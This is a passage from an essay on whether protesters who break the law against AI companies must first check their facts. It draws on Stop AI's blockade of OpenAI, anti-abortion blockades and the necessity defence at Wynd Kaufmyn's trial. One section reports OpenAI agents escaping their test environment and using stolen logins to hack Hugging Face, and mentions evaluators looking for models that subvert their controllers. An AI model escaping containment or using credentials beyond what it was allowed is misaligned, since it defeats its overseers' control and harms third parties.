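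4. A just cause and moderate methods are part of that justification. But people can also reasonably complain if protesters disrupted their lives without finding out whether the cause was real.
5. So before they act, protesters must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk that their claims are mistaken.

A driver stuck behind an Insulate Britain blockade may have no reasonable complaint about being late if the injustice is severe and elections have failed to correct it. But the driver would have a good complaint if the group had never looked into climate change. Bryan accepts that climate change will do far more harm than the blockades did, and that this counts in the group's favour, but he denies that it removes the need to check. Similarly, someone who disrupts office workers to protest against AI can't skip the check on the grounds that eight billion lives are at stake, because that is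 the claim they have to check.

For someone with a free press and access to experts, Bryan describes the reasonable steps roughly as follows:

- Check factual claims against trustworthy news sources, eyewitness reports or experts in the field.
- Discuss the issue with other people, ideally people with a range of views. This could include public debate or putting questions to officials.
- On technical subjects, find experts whom others in the field respect and trust their guidance, but don't ignore dissenters within the field, especially when the issue is highly contentious.
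- Notice which conclusions the evidence can support and which it can't.
- Take seriously the testimony of people who know about the matter at first hand.

He doesn't think this is especially onerous, and it isn't. Most of it amounts to a few weekends of reading and some awkward conversations.

The man who thinks Covid is a hoax will say he has done his research, and he may have watched a hundred hours of video and discussed it with dozens of people. But he hasn't consulted trustworthy sources or experts whom other specialists respect. Under Christensen's rule about credentials, he can't choose his experts by whether they agree with him.

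This answer works only if the respected experts are fairly reliable and people can find out what they think. Bryan believes many Covid protesters were in that position. They had plenty of sources, nobody was severely oppressing them, and they were free to speak and vote. He therefore applies a strong form of the duty to them.

### Oppression, urgency and Edward Snowden

Other protesters have a harder time checking their facts. In Hong Kong, police have raided independent news outlets and arrested journalists, so a dissident there may have no reliable way to confirm a claim about the government. In parts of the United States before the Civil War, the law prohibited teaching Black Americans to read. Bryan thinks that oppression this severe can remove the duty altogether, because everyone's interest in resisting grave injustice outweighs their interest in having protesters check first. Milder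 oppression only weakens the duty, and people should still check their main claims as best they can.

Urgency can weaken the duty too, but it never removes it. Someone trying to prevent an unjust war may have only days to act and may have to rely on partial information. But people in a hurry still have to check what they could have checked earlier. Bryan gives the example of protesting against a supposedly stolen election. The result may be only hours old, but anyone could have found out months before how officials count and verify votes.

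Bryan contrasts two cases. Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents about American surveillance programmes in 2013, had no fixed deadline, but his employers might have caught him gathering the files at any moment. Meanwhile, people were losing their privacy without knowing it. Snowden couldn't discuss the plan widely without giving it away, so Bryan doesn't blame him for not doing so. Snowden also had specialist knowledge of the programmes he exposed, which reduced the risk of a mistake.

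Urgency excuses a failure to check one's facts only if there was too little time to check them. Climate protesters also say that people must act now, but someone who thinks the world has 12 years to cut emissions has time to spend a fortnight reading the IPCC's summary. Bryan therefore thinks that the urgency of climate change does not generally weaken the duty to check, though urgency might weaken it for a protest about some sudden local development.

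### Sharing the work, and two objections

Bryan allows a protest group to divide up the work, so that a few members investigate the facts, for example by reading the IPCC's reports, and the others rely on them. This is easiest in a group with elected delegates or formal votes, where ordinary members monitor the people they have chosen. The ordinary members still bear some responsibility, and must be ready to challenge the group's decisions or leave. In a loose movement without such procedures, each member has to do more of the checking.

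Working together can also improve people's reasoning, because they have to answer one another's questions. Bryan admits that it sometimes makes their reasoning worse, a serious risk when everyone in the group already agrees.

Protesters already risk arrest, prison and public abuse, so it may seem insulting to expect them to check their facts as well. Bryan replies that the duty requires only reasonable steps, demands less of people in unjust conditions, and mostly involves things that would help a campaign anyway. He adds that poor and powerless people also suffer when others protest carelessly. The Covid protests had significant social and epidemiological effects, which didn't fall only on people in power.

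The other objection is that societies learn from protest, including protest by people who are wrong. A foolish demonstration can start a useful argument, and a duty to check might deter the people who would have demonstrated. Bryan answers that the duty excludes only claims that have had almost no scrutiny, and he doubts that public debate gains much from those. Protesters may still be wrong or hold unpopular views. This is a fair answer, and he could add that the duty applies only to breaking the law, so someone who thinks Covid is a hoax can still argue that in a newspaper.

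### What an AI protester could have checked

Stop AI chained OpenAI's door in February 2025, 21 months after Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed the statement on extinction risk. Wynd Kaufmyn feared that humanity might have only one to three years left, but even one year is long enough to read a few surveys and talk to some people who disagree. Nothing forced the group to act that Saturday. The protesters were therefore in much the same position as climate protesters, and urgency would do very little to excuse a failure to check their facts.

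Lack of time could excuse more in other circumstances. If a protester learned on Monday that a company would begin a reckless experiment on Tuesday, she couldn't be expected to investigate it thoroughly. But she should already have looked into whether experiments of that kind are dangerous.

A reasonable check would have included the AI Impacts survey, the 2022 forecasting tournament and a serious attempt to understand why Yann LeCun isn't worried. It should also have covered whether blockades were likely to help. Bryan writes mainly about whether the protester's cause is truthful and just, but his argument also applies to the choice of tactic, because a mistake about blockades burdens an employee who can't get into the office as much as a mistake about AI does.

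Stop AI's members could have divided this work among themselves. Relying on a colleague's research is reasonable until another colleague points out its flaws. Remmelt had done so publicly, criticising both the poll figures and the reasoning in the group's 2024 press release. Members who had trusted the release therefore had a reason to look at the evidence themselves.

### Checking on a secretive company

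AI companies hold some of the most important evidence about AI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Their report gave the public a much better idea of what the agents had done, though the groups called their investigation "brief".

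At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the attack, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they leaked information to the press or worked with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, but he says he had removed sensitive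 details from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI disputes this account. It announced that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.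 OpenAI has not publicly specified the violations, and METR declined to comment.

An outsider can't tell who is right. A company with dangerous technology has good reason to enforce its rules about sensitive information, and people who have just lost their jobs have an incentive to present their conduct favourably. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders may decide to say less. Korbak and colleagues write that this is already happening. But more than two dozen sources still spoke to Axios for its November report on unreleased models.

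Outside evaluators are another way to learn what happens inside AI companies. On September 12 Altman promised them "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work with the company as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the people controlling them.

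The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though OpenAI can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

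So protesters will be able to check some claims about OpenAI's models by reading these reports, but not all of them, and that may weaken their duty to check. Company secrecy is hardly oppression of the kind found in Hong Kong, since protesters in San Francisco can read and publish what they like. But Bryan also accepts that, in general, people have to do only what others could reasonably expect of them, and nobody could reasonably expect a retired teacher to know what OpenAI's engineers write to one another.

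However, secrecy excuses only a failure to check, and is no substitute for the missing evidence. The records OpenAI keeps to itself might be terrifying or dull, so a protester who hasn't seen them can't count them as evidence for a 99% risk. If a company promises openness and then restricts it, that is some reason for suspicion, but not enough to raise an estimate of the risk from 5% to near-certainty.

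Secrecy is much more useful to a protester as a grievance. Suppose a group blocked OpenAI's door to demand the access that Altman promised. Its members could check their main factual claim in an afternoon by comparing the promise with the November terms. They wouldn't need to predict an AI catastrophe, though they would still need to show that lawful pressure had failed and that a blockade would help.

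The comparison with Snowden fits an insider better than an outside protester. An employee who had seen alarming test results and was considering leaking them illegally would have first-hand knowledge and good reason not to consult widely. The three researchers are not an example, since they deny leaking anything. A protester can discuss AI risk openly without exposing any plan, so does not have the employee's reason for avoiding discussion.

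### Careful people who are wrong

Opposition to Covid rules didn't always depend on a conspiracy theory, such as the belief that there was no virus. In EPPC's *The Rising Biosecurity Surveillance Regime* (2022), a former director of the medical ethics programme at the University of California, Irvine, endorsed civil disobedience against vaccine mandates. He had first challenged the university's mandate in federal court, on behalf of people who already had immunity from infection. He may have been wrong about mandates, but he had relevant expertise and had put his case where opponents could answer it.

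Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, argue that lockdowns could be justified in theory, but that leaders imposed them without checking the facts as carefully as such severe restrictions required. Van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers*, reply that this case against the first lockdowns rests on factual errors. They add that they are not defending lockdowns, only insisting that philosophers get the facts right. If they are right, such errors are embarrassing in a paper about the duty to check one's facts, but Winsberg and his colleagues would still not be comparable to the hoax believers, because they published their reasoning and specialists could find the errors.

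A protester against AI could be wrong in the same respectable way. Suppose she spends six months reading the surveys and the sceptics, questions engineers who disagree with her, and concludes that AI will probably escape human control by 2030 and that a blockade would help prevent it. If the danger turns out never to have been serious, the employees she locked out will have lost a morning for nothing. They can say that she was mistaken, but not that she failed to check the evidence. They could make that second criticism of a protester who took the same belief from a single video, even if he turned out to be right.

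Checking one's facts carefully is still not enough to justify a blockade. Remmelt probably did more checking than Bryan would ask of him, but the case for a 99% risk remained weak. A protester can consult all the right people and then give their objections too little weight, so anyone judging her has to consider what the evidence supports as well as how hard she worked to collect it.

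## Abortion clinic blockades, and the objection that sincerity would license everyone

Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion movement that Randall Terry founded in 1986, staged the best-known American blockades of the late 1980s. Its slogan, according to Brown University, was "If you believe abortion is murder, act like it's murder". Wynd Kaufmyn's "Imagine if you believed that" is the same kind of argument. In both, the belief is taken as given and the question is what a decent person who held it would do.

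Operation Rescue tried to close abortion clinics by blocking them. "We would sit there, 100, 200, 500 people and not let anyone in," its founder, Randall Terry, recalled in The Christian Post's *Pro life leader we must create social tension to end abortion*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *NOW v. Operation Rescue* (1989) that the group advertised its protests without naming the clinics it would block. The Los Angeles Times' *500,000 Arrests Seen in Clinic Protests in ’89* reported about 9,000 arrests in six months, some 1,000 of them in Atlanta. Terry expected more than half a million arrests the following year. He later put the total at about 75,000 between 1987 and 1994.

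Terry had two aims, much as Stop AI did. He said that each blockade saved the babies who would have died that day, and he also wanted to raise social tension until the country outlawed abortion again. His claim about saving babies assumes that the women turned away by a blockade didn't come back later.

American Life League's *Rescue Missions* quotes an opponent who accepted part of the argument. Vicki Kaplan of the National Abortion Rights Action League said she respected the protesters' right to try to stop her if they thought she was committing murder. She added that perhaps they even had an obligation to, but asked why, in that case, they weren't using the most effective means.

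### The Tilson case

In the summer of 1991 thousands of anti-abortion protesters came to Wichita, Kansas. One of them fastened himself to a clinic's front gate with a U-lock, according to KMUW's *Kansas' Abortion Past Could Foretell Its Future* (2018). On August 3 police arrested another, Elizabeth Tilson, for blocking the entrance to a family planning clinic. The municipal court fined her $1,000 and sentenced her to six months in jail.

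Tilson appealed to the district court and pleaded necessity, the defence that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Judge Paul Clark let her call expert witnesses on when life begins. The city called none because it considered the question irrelevant. In July 1992 Clark ruled that Tilson had trespassed but that the aim of saving a human life justified the trespass. John Cowles, a lawyer who later filed a brief against the ruling for another clinic, called it "an enormous departure from precedent" in The Seattle Times' *Judge Rules Human Life Begins At Conception* (1992).

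The Supreme Court of Kansas reversed the ruling in *City of Wichita v. Tilson* (1993), mainly because the US Constitution protected abortion, so no court could treat it as a harm that justified a crime. The judges found that every appellate court to consider the question had agreed. They added that letting personal beliefs justify such crimes, "no matter how sincere or well-intended", would lead to chaos and be "tantamount to sanctioning anarchy".

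The main reason depended on the federal right to abortion, which the US Supreme Court ended in 2022. The worry about sincere belief remains regardless of abortion law, and it applies equally to people who blockade AI companies.

Some legislators have wanted the opposite rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill Offers Defense to Abortion Protesters* describes a 1985 Missouri bill that would have offered the necessity defence to anyone who committed a misdemeanour in the "good faith belief" that it was needed to save human life from an imminent threat. Its sponsor, O'Connor, said, "We ought to treat them the same whether we agree with them or not." Under that wording, Stop AI's members could have asked for the defence too, and so could a man who chained the doors of a vaccination centre because he thought the vaccine was killing people.

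### The symmetry objection

When judges warn of chaos, they seem to be predicting that lawbreaking will spread. Pineda (2013) quotes an early version of the warning from the majority of a US government commission on violence, which held in 1969 that "lawlessness cannot be justified on the grounds of individual belief". But there is also an objection that doesn't depend on anyone copying anyone else. Applied to AI, it runs as follows:

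1. Suppose that an activist's sincere belief that AI will probably kill everyone, and that her blockade will help prevent it, is enough to justify the blockade.
2. If sincere belief of this kind is enough for her, it is enough for everyone.
3. Many other people believe just as sincerely that by breaking the law they can prevent something terrible.
4. So their lawbreaking is justified too, even when they are badly mistaken.
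5. But some of it is plainly not justified.
6. Therefore sincere belief is not enough to justify the activist's blockade.

This is the symmetry objection. A reader can accept the fifth premise without having a view on abortion, since anyone who thinks Tilson was right can consider the man at the vaccination centre instead.

A strict defender of the belief-relative standard could deny the fifth premise and say that the man is justified too. But then knowing that an act is justified no longer helps anyone else decide how to respond to it. The patients he locks out would learn that he means well, but not whether they should put up with the blockade.

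### Raz, Lefkowitz and Madsen on a right to disobey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained in 1979 why a right to disobey would have to extend to one's opponents. His example, in a chapter that Bedau (1991) reprints in *Civil Disobedience in Focus*, is free speech. The Soviet Union let people express views the Communist Party liked, but even someone who thought the Party was correct would have to admit that this wasn't freedom of expression, because that freedom has to cover false opinions too. More generally, a right to do something includes a right to do it when you shouldn't. So if there is a right to civil disobedience, people with terrible causes have it as well.

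Raz thinks there is no right to civil disobedience in a liberal state, which he defines as one whose laws adequately protect everyone's right to take part in politics. People there can already campaign for any cause, good or bad. Disobedience may still be justified, but only if the cause is right, and the protester can't ask people who reject the cause to tolerate her methods.

Raz also considers the complaint that it is unfair to break the law for your own cause while denying others the same option. He replies that it isn't unfair if you defend your act by showing that the cause is just. Everyone may then disobey for an equally just cause, and nobody, including you, may do so for a bad one. This avoids the symmetry objection, because the justification no longer depends on sincerity. But Operation Rescue and the clinics' defenders could both adopt Raz's principle, and each would think it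 supported them.

In *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, Lefkowitz (2007) argues that people have a limited right to disobey the law, even in a liberal democracy. Debate has to stop at some point so that people can vote, and the losers can sometimes fairly say that they would have won with more time or money. Lefkowitz wants to reduce the role of this kind of luck in politics. He concludes that citizens must either obey the law or disobey it publicly.

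*Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law* (Pizzato 2018) sets out the conditions. The protest must communicate a view without coercing anyone. Its aim may be mistaken but must be reasonable, which requires, among other things, respecting everyone's basic rights. Protesters must accept the legal penalty. The state may fine or even jail them, but it shouldn't condemn them merely for protesting in this way.

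The argument about luck fits AI protesters well, because they are up against some of the richest companies in the world and, if they are right about the timing, there may be no later vote to win. The ban on coercion is harder for them to meet. It clearly rules out a blockade that keeps patients out of a clinic all day. Stop AI's Saturday blockade kept hardly anyone out, but the group meant to obstruct OpenAI as well as to persuade people.

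Requiring a reasonable aim helps more with AI than with abortion. Each side of the abortion dispute accuses the other of violating someone's basic rights, so they would disagree about whose aim is reasonable. A demand to halt AGI doesn't obviously violate anyone's basic rights.

Pizzato finds a gap in Lefkowitz's argument. Disobedience may help people take part in politics, but this doesn't explain why it is permissible despite the duty to obey the law. Lefkowitz could fill the gap by showing that the value of such protest always outweighs the value of obedience, but that would be hard to do.

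Tine Hindkjaer Madsen requires more than a reasonable belief. In UA Magazine's *Civil Disobedience in Democracies* (2019), she argues that a majority's decision doesn't bind a citizen if the stakes are high and the citizen knows the decision is wrong. Her *Civil Disobedience, Epistocracy, and the Question of whether Superior Political Judgment Defeats Majority Authority* (2020) compares this view with epistocracy, or rule by people with better political judgment. She has also criticised Brownlee for basing a right to disobey on conviction alone. Madsen argues that if people may disobey because their autonomy matters, the right can't cover acts that violate other people's autonomy.

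Nobody can know something false, so Madsen's rule excludes everyone who is mistaken. But a person with a false conviction usually thinks she knows, and Tilson and the clinic's staff could each have claimed the exemption. Experts disagree too much for an AI protester to claim to know that catastrophe is coming. She might know that AI companies are taking a serious risk without the public's consent, which is a better basis for a protest.

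### Do AI protesters have better evidence?

An AI protester can reply that she never relied on sincerity alone. She can say her blockade is justified because the evidence supports her belief but not the belief of the man at the vaccination centre. This evidence-relative standard rejects the first premise. It works well against people who ignore overwhelming evidence or fail in their duty to check.

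The standard works less well when informed people disagree. The surveys of AI experts found median extinction estimates of a few percent, and individual estimates varied enormously. This evidence counts against someone whose case depends on a 99% risk, but it may allow two careful people to reach opposite conclusions about whether to slow AI down. Both then meet the standard, and the symmetry objection applies to them again.

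Tilson had evidence too. Her experts testified that life begins at conception, nobody contradicted them in court, and they may well have been right in the biological sense. But the two sides mainly disagree about whether an embryo has the same right to life as a child and what a pregnant woman owes it, and medical experts can't settle those questions.

So perhaps the important difference is that people disagree about AI mainly because they expect different things to happen, and about abortion mainly because they have different moral views. The contrast isn't complete, because Tilson also said that abortion harms women and their relatives, which is partly a factual claim, and people who agree about the odds of an AI catastrophe can disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Still, it is largely correct, and an AI protester can say that what happens will eventually show whether she was right.

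But this difference makes the AI protester's position harder to defend. Few people would give up a moral conviction because a survey of experts went against it, and we might think less of them if they did. But an amateur who rejects the usual expert view about what a technology will do owes everyone an explanation. Tilson could reasonably say that no profession had the authority to overrule her conscience, but the AI protester can't say that about a forecast. Events may eventually show whether the forecast was right, but not in time to help the protester decide whether to lock a door this year.

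### Rights without justification, and limits on means

Raz's distinction suggests another reply. Two people can each have a right to publish contradictory opinions, and granting them that right doesn't imply that either opinion is correct. Similarly, sincere protesters on every side might have a right to disobey without all of them being justified.

Of the four replies, this one works best when the evidence is disputed, because nobody has to decide who is correct before granting the right. But Stop AI wrote that its actions "were justified", and a right would show only that other people should tolerate them. Lefkowitz's version would still allow the protesters to be fined.

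People can tolerate their opponents' lawbreaking only if it doesn't do too much harm, so a right for everyone must limit the methods it protects, most obviously by banning violence. In 1993 a gunman killed Dr. David Gunn outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. The next year Paul Hill killed Dr. John Bayard Britton and his escort, James Barrett, at another clinic in the city. Hill also wanted to plead necessity, as a Mississippi court noted in *Beverly McMillan v. City of Jackson, Mississippi*. A ban on violence separates Hill from Tilson without requiring anyone to judge their beliefs about abortion.

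After Gunn's death, Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act of 1994, which made it a federal crime to obstruct a clinic's entrance, even peacefully. Ms. Magazine's *Arrests in Memphis as Antiabortion Training Camp Sparks New Era* (2025) credits the law and the efforts of abortion-rights supporters with ending the blockades for decades.

Requiring nonviolence isn't enough, since a peaceful crowd can stop a patient from getting treatment. Raz points out that some nonviolent and even lawful acts, such as a strike by ambulance drivers, can do more damage than many violent ones. The limits therefore also have to cover coercion and danger to others.

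Believers have a reason to ignore the limits. If a gunman were about to kill a hundred children in a school, hardly anyone would tell the rescuers to hold up signs on the sidewalk. Someone told to "act like it's murder" can make that comparison, and so can someone warned of extinction. A sincere person will keep to the limits only if she takes seriously the chance that she is wrong, or sees that people equally sure of the opposite have to keep to them too.

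### Someone who breaks the law to speed AI up

Imagine an engineer who believes that advanced AI will soon cure many diseases. About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, every month of delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. A government agency is about to order a one-month pause in training a new model so that inspectors can test it. The engineer chains the agency's doors shut to stop the order from going out.

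He is sincere and has read the research. He can cite the 2024 survey in which most AI researchers thought the benefits at least matched the risks, and he too can ask the public to imagine believing what he believes.

A Stop AI member will think the engineer is being reckless. If the pause lowered the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 of the eight billion people alive, in expectation, which is more than the 500,000 who would die because of it. But if it lowered the chance by only half as much, it would save 400,000, and on these figures the engineer would be right to oppose it. Nobody can measure such small differences, so each of them can pick a plausible number and conclude that a blockade is justified.

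The Stop AI member has one argument the engineer can't fully match. Extinction is permanent and would prevent all future generations, while a delayed cure still arrives. This is a good reason for governments to be more careful with AI than with an ordinary medicine.

It is harder to use this argument to justify individuals breaking the law. The engineer can reply that patients who die waiting can't be brought back, and that a pause might make extinction more likely by giving a less careful country the lead. Tilson could add that nobody can undo an abortion.

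### A rule for both sides

If the engineer and the Stop AI member had to agree on a rule without knowing who was right, neither would want sincere people to be free to do whatever their beliefs seemed to require, because each would then have to put up with the other's sabotage. They could agree that only people with a just cause may break the law, but each would believe their own cause was just and take the rule as permission.

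A ban on all political lawbreaking would treat every cause equally, but it would also have condemned the sit-ins against segregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Bertrand Russell's complaint that the people who control the media give the supporters of unpopular views little chance of a hearing unless they do something sensational. Anyone who might one day hold an unpopular view has reason to allow some disobedience.

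A rule close to Lefkowitz's would let anyone whose belief has reasonable support openly break a minor law to draw attention to it, as long as they endangered nobody, didn't try to force the outcome and accepted the penalty. The engineer would be allowed to sit in the agency's lobby and refuse to leave, but not to stop the order from going out. Each side could tolerate the other's protests, because they would cause it little more than inconvenience.

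The authorities would have to apply the rule evenly, and they may not. After the Justice Department vowed to limit prosecutions under the FACE Act, an anti-abortion group called this an "opportunity" to return to peaceful civil disobedience, according to The Christian Post. In December 2025 about 25 people blockaded a Planned Parenthood health centre in Memphis, although Tennessee already bans abortion, and Ms. Magazine reports that 14 were arrested. An AI protester who hopes a sympathetic government will be lenient should expect the next government to be lenient towards her opponents.

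Under this rule, Stop AI's February 2025 blockade is a borderline case. The protesters acted openly and kept hardly anyone from working, but the police had offered them a sidewalk a few feet away, and chaining a door does more than express an opinion. The blockade might qualify as publicity, but a campaign like the one the group described in its 2024 press release, to keep blocking doors until work on AGI stopped, would not. An activist who is sure that AI will kill everyone will find that restriction intolerable, and so will an engineer who is sure that delay is killing people.

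## The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, and what courts ask about a defendant's belief

Stop AI's February 2025 blockade was a borderline case under a rule that both sides of the AI dispute could accept. But the jury that tried Wynd Kaufmyn had to apply California law, which has its own test of whether a belief was good enough to act on.

Before he locked the chain, Guido Reichstadter told the crowd, "We have the right of necessity," as KQED reported. Elizabeth Tilson had pleaded the necessity defence in Kansas, saying that she blocked a clinic to prevent a greater harm.

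Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner with trespass and other misdemeanours. None denied blocking the door. They wanted a trial because it would draw attention to their cause. Stop AI said it would be the first time "a jury of normal people" considered whether AI could cause extinction.

In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was onstage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Altman's lawyers objected, and the court quashed the subpoena in December. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the defence still hoped to call Altman as a witness. He had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", and Kaufmyn thought his testimony would support a plea of necessity.

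Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (Local News Matters, June 10, 2026) reports that she was convicted of unlawful assembly, failing to leave the scene of a riot, interfering with a business, and trespassing in order to do so. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the interference charge over free speech concerns. This left the trespass conviction in place.

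Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. She was sentenced to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. She entered jail on August 14, 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

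### Did the jury consider necessity?

Mishaan had planned to plead necessity, but a defendant needs the judge's permission to put that defence to a jury. According to the Sightline Institute (2019), a think tank in Seattle, the judge may have to decide both whether the defendant can present evidence for each part of the defence and whether that evidence is strong enough for the jury to consider the defence.

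Kaufmyn seems to have won the first decision. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, testified as her expert witness, and his expertise has little bearing on who sat in front of a door. She may have won the second decision too. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that the jurors were asked to consider that question. But neither the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement of the verdict nor Gazetteer SF's account of the sentence mentions an instruction on necessity.

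So the jurors probably considered the defence and rejected it. If Begert withheld it from them, though, they had little choice but to convict someone who admitted what she had done, and we can't tell from their verdict what they thought of her belief.

### The six things a defendant must prove

California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM 3403, requires the defendant to prove all of the following:

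1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

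She has to show that each item is more likely true than not. This is an easier standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but she loses if the jury finds the evidence on any item evenly balanced.

The instruction combines standards that philosophers separate. The fourth item is belief-relative, the fifth is close to evidence-relative, and the others mainly concern the facts. Jason Short, the policeman who smashed a car window to rescue a doll, would do well on this test because he sincerely and reasonably thought a baby was dying and had no time to look for the owner. The passer-by who had watched the owner strap the doll in would satisfy the fourth item but not the fifth.

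Kaufmyn easily satisfies the sixth item because she doesn't build AI. An AI company that broke the law to win the race, on the ground that somebody worse would otherwise win it, might find it harder. The third item compares the danger a protest creates with the danger it *avoids*, which may be much smaller than the danger the protester fears. A chain on the door of a closed office endangers few people. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", but her announcement doesn't identify anyone the protesters put in danger. Still, if the blockade didn't reduce the risk from AI, even a small danger to someone trapped behind the door would be greater than the danger it avoided.

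### What she had to believe

Nobody seems to have doubted Kaufmyn's sincerity. But the fourth item requires that she believed the *act* was necessary, not only that AI may kill everyone. She said she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm". A prosecutor could argue that someone who blocks a door for publicity doesn't believe that blocking it will itself prevent anything. The defence could answer that people rightly believe sounding a fire alarm is necessary, even though the alarm doesn't put out the fire.

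The fifth item concerns what a reasonable person would have believed. Russell's evidence and the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Altman signed, could both help Kaufmyn here. Kaufmyn didn't have to show that catastrophe was more likely than not, and a 5% chance of extinction would be plenty. Someone who smells gas can reasonably break down a neighbour's door even if they think an explosion quite unlikely, as long as there is no safer way to deal with the leak.

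But the reasonable person also has to believe that chaining this door would help, which is outside Russell's field. Kaufmyn would have needed other evidence for that, perhaps from a historian of protest movements, and more than hope to link the blockade to a lower risk of extinction.

### Can an emergency be planned?

The necessity defence was made for people who have minutes or hours to act, and Kaufmyn's timeline of one to three years, though frighteningly soon, is much longer than that. In an interview from jail, she told Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that AI systems "will eventually take control and, ultimately, may kill all of us", and the word "eventually" does not suit a claim of emergency.

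In the same interview she gave reasons that don't depend on a forecast, including surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israel's use of AI in Gaza. These reasons make an emergency easier to prove, because harm that is already happening is certainly imminent. But they make it harder to prove that the blockade was useful, since locking a door in San Francisco on a Saturday would not have prevented any of those harms.

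In April 2026, a few weeks before the verdict, the California Court of Appeal ruled on the necessity defense in *People v. Hsiung*. Wayne Hsiung co-founded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere (DxE). He and hundreds of activists entered an egg farm in 2018 and a duck farm in 2019, took birds and shut down each farm for hours, according to the Sonoma County District Attorney's *DxE Co-Founder Ordered to Pay $191,704 in Restitution*. The Animal Legal & Historical Center records that a jury convicted him of two counts of trespass and one of conspiracy to commit trespass.

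The trial judge refused to let Hsiung plead necessity. The judge found "some inherent conflict" between facing an immediate danger and organising an event to combat it (transcript, Nonhuman Rights Project, *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10*, 2025). The Court of Appeal also rejected the defence.

Stop AI's blockade has the same weakness. The protesters arrived with a chain, a large padlock and a bullhorn. That they had time to get this equipment makes it harder to argue that AI was about to kill people that Saturday.

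The judge's point is weaker as a moral argument, though. Suppose engineers discover that a dam will probably burst in a month, and the authorities won't listen. Villagers who spend a week planning how to break in and open the sluice gates are not pretending that there is a danger. Their planning counts against them only if they could have used the week to solve the problem lawfully. A threat can be slow to arrive and still leave little time for an effective response, and AI activists think AI is such a threat.

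The law also favours people who act quickly, which conflicts with Bryan's duty to check one's facts. Six months of reading surveys and arguing with sceptics would help a protester meet that duty, but make it much harder for her to claim she acted in an emergency. Civil disobedience is deliberate by definition, so a defence that deliberation weakens will rarely apply to it.

### Being wrong about the law

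Hsiung did win on another point. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that he should have been allowed to argue that he mistakenly thought necessity protected him. Conspiracy and trespass with intent to interfere with a business both require specific intent, and an honest mistake about the law can show that a defendant lacked it. Before acting, Hsiung had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful.

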